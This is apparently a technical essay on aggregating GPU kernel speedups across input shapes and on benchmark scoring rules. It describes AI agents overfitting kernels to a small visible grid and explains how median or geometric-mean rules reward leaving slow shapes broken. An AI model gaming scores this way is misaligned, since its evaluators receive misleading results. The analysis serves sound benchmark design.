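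Suppose kernel A takes 10 microseconds at one shape and 100 at another, while kernel B takes 20 and 50. A's speedups over B are 2 and 0.5, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25. B's speedups over A are 0.5 and 2, which also average 1.25, so each kernel appears to be 25% faster than the other. The geometric mean is 1 either way. As the textbook section *Choosing the Right Mean* explains, the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the choice of reference kernel doesn't affect the comparison.

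Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong", because it isn't proportional to the time that anyone spends waiting. Smith reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace's own paper, in which program 1 has a weight of 0.6 and program 2 a weight of 0.4:

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
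|---|---|---|---|
| Time for program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time for program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted arithmetic mean of times | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean of times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the slowest by the first mean and the fastest by the second. Smith solves this by adding up the times and then dividing by the reference machine's total. This also removes the inconsistency that worried Fleming and Wallace, since swapping the machines inverts the ratio of their totals.

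Smith is right if the weights describe a real workload. Without such weights, the total depends on which sizes the designer chose, and one large matrix can dominate it. The geometric mean is then a reasonable summary of how the kernel compares at a typical shape in the list, but it doesn't measure time saved. A fixed-shape task avoids this problem because all of these averages give the same speedup for a single shape.

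The choice matters little when the speedups are similar. In *Astra*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) optimized three kernels from SGLang, a program for serving language models. They take the geometric mean of speedups over test shapes because it treats speedups and slowdowns symmetrically and reduces the influence of outliers. Their multi-agent system sped up the three kernels by factors of 1.26, 1.25 and 1.46. The arithmetic and geometric means of these factors are both 1.32, and the ratio of total times is 1.29.

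A single agent reached speedups of 0.73, 1.18 and 1.48 on three kernels. The arithmetic mean of these is 1.13, the geometric mean that Wei and colleagues report is 1.08, and the ratio of total times is only 1.01. The agent slowed down the first kernel by tuning it on unrepresentative inputs that the agent had created itself.

### An Ising kernel that gained on one grid

Gallego scores each kernel on the Metal-Sci tasks by the geometric mean of its roofline fractions. The roofline cancels out when comparing two kernels on the same shapes, so the search keeps a new kernel whenever the geometric mean of its speedups over the current one exceeds 1. Gallego chose this mean because it "discourages overfit to one regime". It does so better than an arithmetic mean would, but a gain at one size can still offset losses at others. With three sizes, doubling the speed at one offsets a drop to 0.71 times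 the current speed at both of the others.

Claude Opus 4.7's Ising kernel is a mild case. Opus moved a five-entry table into the fast memory shared by each thread block, which requires the threads to wait for one another before they use it. The visible grids have 256, 1,024 and 2,048 points per side. The kernel's overall speedup is 1.13, but it runs at 0.96 times the baseline speed on both larger grids, which implies a speedup of about 1.13³ ÷ 0.96² ≈ 1.57 on the smallest.

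That grid has only 1.2% of the points in the three grids combined. If running time were proportional to the number of points, one run of each grid would take almost 4% longer with the new kernel. A search that compared total times, the median or the worst case would have rejected the new kernel. A search that used the arithmetic mean of the speedups, about 1.16, would also have accepted it.

The held-out test also exposed the slowdown, but a list of the three visible speedups would have been enough to find the problem.

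The slowdowns are small, and the second AI auditor considered them noise. Gallego kept the overfitting classification because the kernel was slower on all the larger grids. Even if the auditor was right, the kernel was faster only on the smallest grid.

### Production weights in Atrex-Bench

Atrex-Bench takes its weights and shapes from the same traces of Alibaba's services. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* describes a four-step calculation.

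1. For each application, the researchers measure an operator's share of GPU time separately while the model processes prompts and while it generates tokens. If the operator runs in both phases, they take the plain average of the two shares.
2. They multiply this share by the application's fraction of all the hours that the company's accelerators ran, add up the results over all applications, and rescale them so that the 30 weights sum to 1.
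3. For each shape where the new kernel is correct, they divide the roofline time by the kernel's time. The operator's score is the median of these fractions, or zero if no shape is correct.
4. The final score is the weighted sum of the 30 operator scores.

In symbols, for an operator i:

S_i = median over correct shapes of (roofline time ÷ kernel time)

final score = sum over operators of w_i × S_i

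The main attention operator has a weight of 36.1%, a mixture-of-experts layer 10.4%, and an 8-bit matrix multiplication 8.5%. If all 440 shapes counted equally, the weight of attention would fall to 5.7%, and the weight of RMS normalization, which has 56 shapes, would rise from 2.5% to 12.7%.

The researchers rejected a geometric mean because a single failed operator would make the whole score zero. Gallego deliberately accepts this effect within a task, so that a kernel's speed at one size can't make up for incorrect results at another. The effect is more reasonable for one kernel at three sizes than for an agent's work on 30 separate operators.

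#### GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7

Six AI systems wrote kernels for the benchmark in FlyDSL, a language that hardly appears in their training data. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shapes, averaged over operators | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Roofline fraction, unweighted median over operators | 0.129 | 0.104 |
| Roofline fraction with production weights | 0.107 | 0.059 |
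| Speed relative to PyTorch's compiler, median | 3.06 | 2.29 |
| Speed relative to the production kernel, median | 0.85 | 0.99 |

GPT-5.5's lead grows from 1.2-fold to 1.8-fold with the production weights. The operators with the largest weights are compute-bound, and Opus's median on compute-bound operators is 0.009, compared with 0.074 for GPT-5.5. Opus does well on operators limited by memory bandwidth, where its median is 0.207.

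Two of them account for nearly all of GPT-5.5's 0.048 lead over Opus. On the main attention operator, GPT-5.5 reaches 0.07 of the roofline and Opus reaches 0.01, which adds about 0.022 to the lead. On the mixture-of-experts layer, GPT-5.5 reaches 0.22 and Opus has no score, which adds about 0.023.

The missing score is probably due to the time limit. Every system's kernel for that layer was correct at all 23 shapes, although Opus passed only with a fallback that wasn't written in FlyDSL. Across the benchmark, Opus had exactly 23 results that were correct but exceeded the time limit, probably at these same 23 shapes. Zero is a fair score for a kernel too slow to time, but the published rule gives zero only to operators with no correct shape.

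Missing scores also explain part of the difference between the weighted and unweighted results. The unweighted medians leave out operators without a score (two for Opus and one for GPT-5.5). Counting these as zero would lower the medians to about 0.05 for Opus and 0.10 for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5 would score roughly twice as high as Opus even without production weights.

Opus leads in the last row of the table, which compares each kernel with the one Alibaba runs in production. That comparison is unweighted and includes only the operators that each model implemented correctly. A weighted comparison with the production kernels would best estimate the time the company would save, and the benchmark records the running times needed to calculate it.

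#### What the weights leave out

The weights apply only to operators. Within an operator, the median counts every shape equally, so how often each of the 25 attention shapes occurs doesn't affect the median. In the three-shape example, the median speedup would be 1.00 whatever the call counts.

The plain average over the two phases also distorts the weights. Suppose an operator takes 50% of the time spent processing prompts and 10% of the time spent generating tokens, and generation takes 90% of the total time. The operator's true share is 14%, but the plain average is 30% before rescaling.

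Adding up roofline fractions also undervalues progress on very slow kernels. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 on the main attention operator would halve its running time and add 0.0036 to the score. Going from 0.23 to 0.32 on the operator that writes to the attention cache (weight 4.0%) would add just as much but cut that operator's time by only 28%. An agent optimizing this score might reasonably work on the cache operator, even though a score based on total time would reward the attention improvement more.

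### When some shapes fail

A kernel that fails on a shape has no meaningful speedup there, so every rule needs a convention for failures. Suppose the kernel in the three-shape example raises an error at the large shape instead of running slowly.

| Rule | Large shape slow | Large shape fails |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, failures count as 0 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| Geometric mean over correct shapes | 1.47 | 2.00 |
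| Median over correct shapes | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Zero if any shape fails | 1.47 | 0 |

Under the second and third rules, a kernel gets a better score by failing on the shapes where it is slow. Atrex-Bench uses the third rule within each operator. GPT-5.5's kernels failed on 30 of the 440 shapes, all in four operators. If an operator has at least one correct shape, its failures don't lower its score and can raise it. The benchmark reports the share of correct shapes separately, so a careful reader can notice the problem, but a search that optimizes only the final score is not penalized for leaving those shapes broken.

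Younesian and colleagues avoid this within a task by requiring a correct result at every shape. Across tasks, they count failures as zero in the arithmetic mean but leave them out of the geometric mean, so an agent can get a higher geometric mean by failing on its hardest tasks.

If the caller can detect the error and run the baseline kernel instead, the fairest convention is to count the baseline's time for that shape plus the time lost on the failed attempt. The total-time ratio in the example would then be just under 1.01. This doesn't work when the kernel returns a wrong result without an error, because the caller can't tell that it needs to run the baseline. A task should therefore treat a silent wrong result as a failure of the whole kernel.

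### Timing noise and minimum speeds

Before averaging over shapes, an evaluator has to reduce the repeated runs at each shape to a single time. FlashInfer-Bench takes their mean, which a single interruption can raise. Gallego takes the median of ten runs, repeats this three times, and uses the middle result. Atrex-Bench also uses a median. Its evaluator checks that the chip's clock speed is fixed, empties the cache between runs, and tests each shape in a separate process.

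These precautions reduce noise within a session but not between sessions. In Metal-Sci, Gallego saw roofline fractions on held-out sizes shift by tens of percentage points between sessions because of chip temperature and leftover cache contents. This is another reason to time the baseline alongside the new kernel, and only their ratio should enter the score.

The remaining noise affects some rules more than others. Suppose a new kernel is exactly as fast as the baseline at 32 shapes, and each measured speedup has independent, normally distributed noise of 3%. The arithmetic and geometric means will both be within about 1% of the true value in most tests. fast_1 will be around 50%, as if half of the shapes had improved. A lower threshold such as 0.95 avoids most of this problem. The worst-case speedup will average about 0.94, so an equally fast kernel will look like a regression.

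A search like Gallego's, which accepts any increase in the score, can also accept a candidate whose score rose only because of noise. If ten candidates are equally fast and the score has 1% noise, the highest score will be about 1.5% above the true value. Requiring an improvement larger than the noise would prevent most of these errors, though it would also reject some small real gains.

The worst case is more useful as a requirement than as a score. A task can require a minimum at every shape, like the 0.9 in the running example's specification, and rank kernels by total time. Under the same noise assumptions, a minimum of 0.95 would reject the unchanged kernel in 79% of tests, but a minimum of 0.90 would reject it in only about 1%.

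A limit of 0.90 still permits small losses. The Ising kernel would have passed, since its worst visible speedup was 0.96. The ranking should therefore use total time rather than another average of speedups, which could again reward a gain on one small grid.

In the three-shape example, the kernel fails on minimum speedup because its speedup at the large shape is 0.8. The programmer can fix this by sending large inputs to the old kernel. With the real call counts, the ratio of total times then rises from 2.53 to 2.67 if choosing the kernel takes no time. If the choice adds a microsecond to every call, the ratio falls to 2.18, because the 1,000 small calls lose more time in total than the single large call saves. An evaluator should therefore time the complete function the application calls, including the dispatcher.
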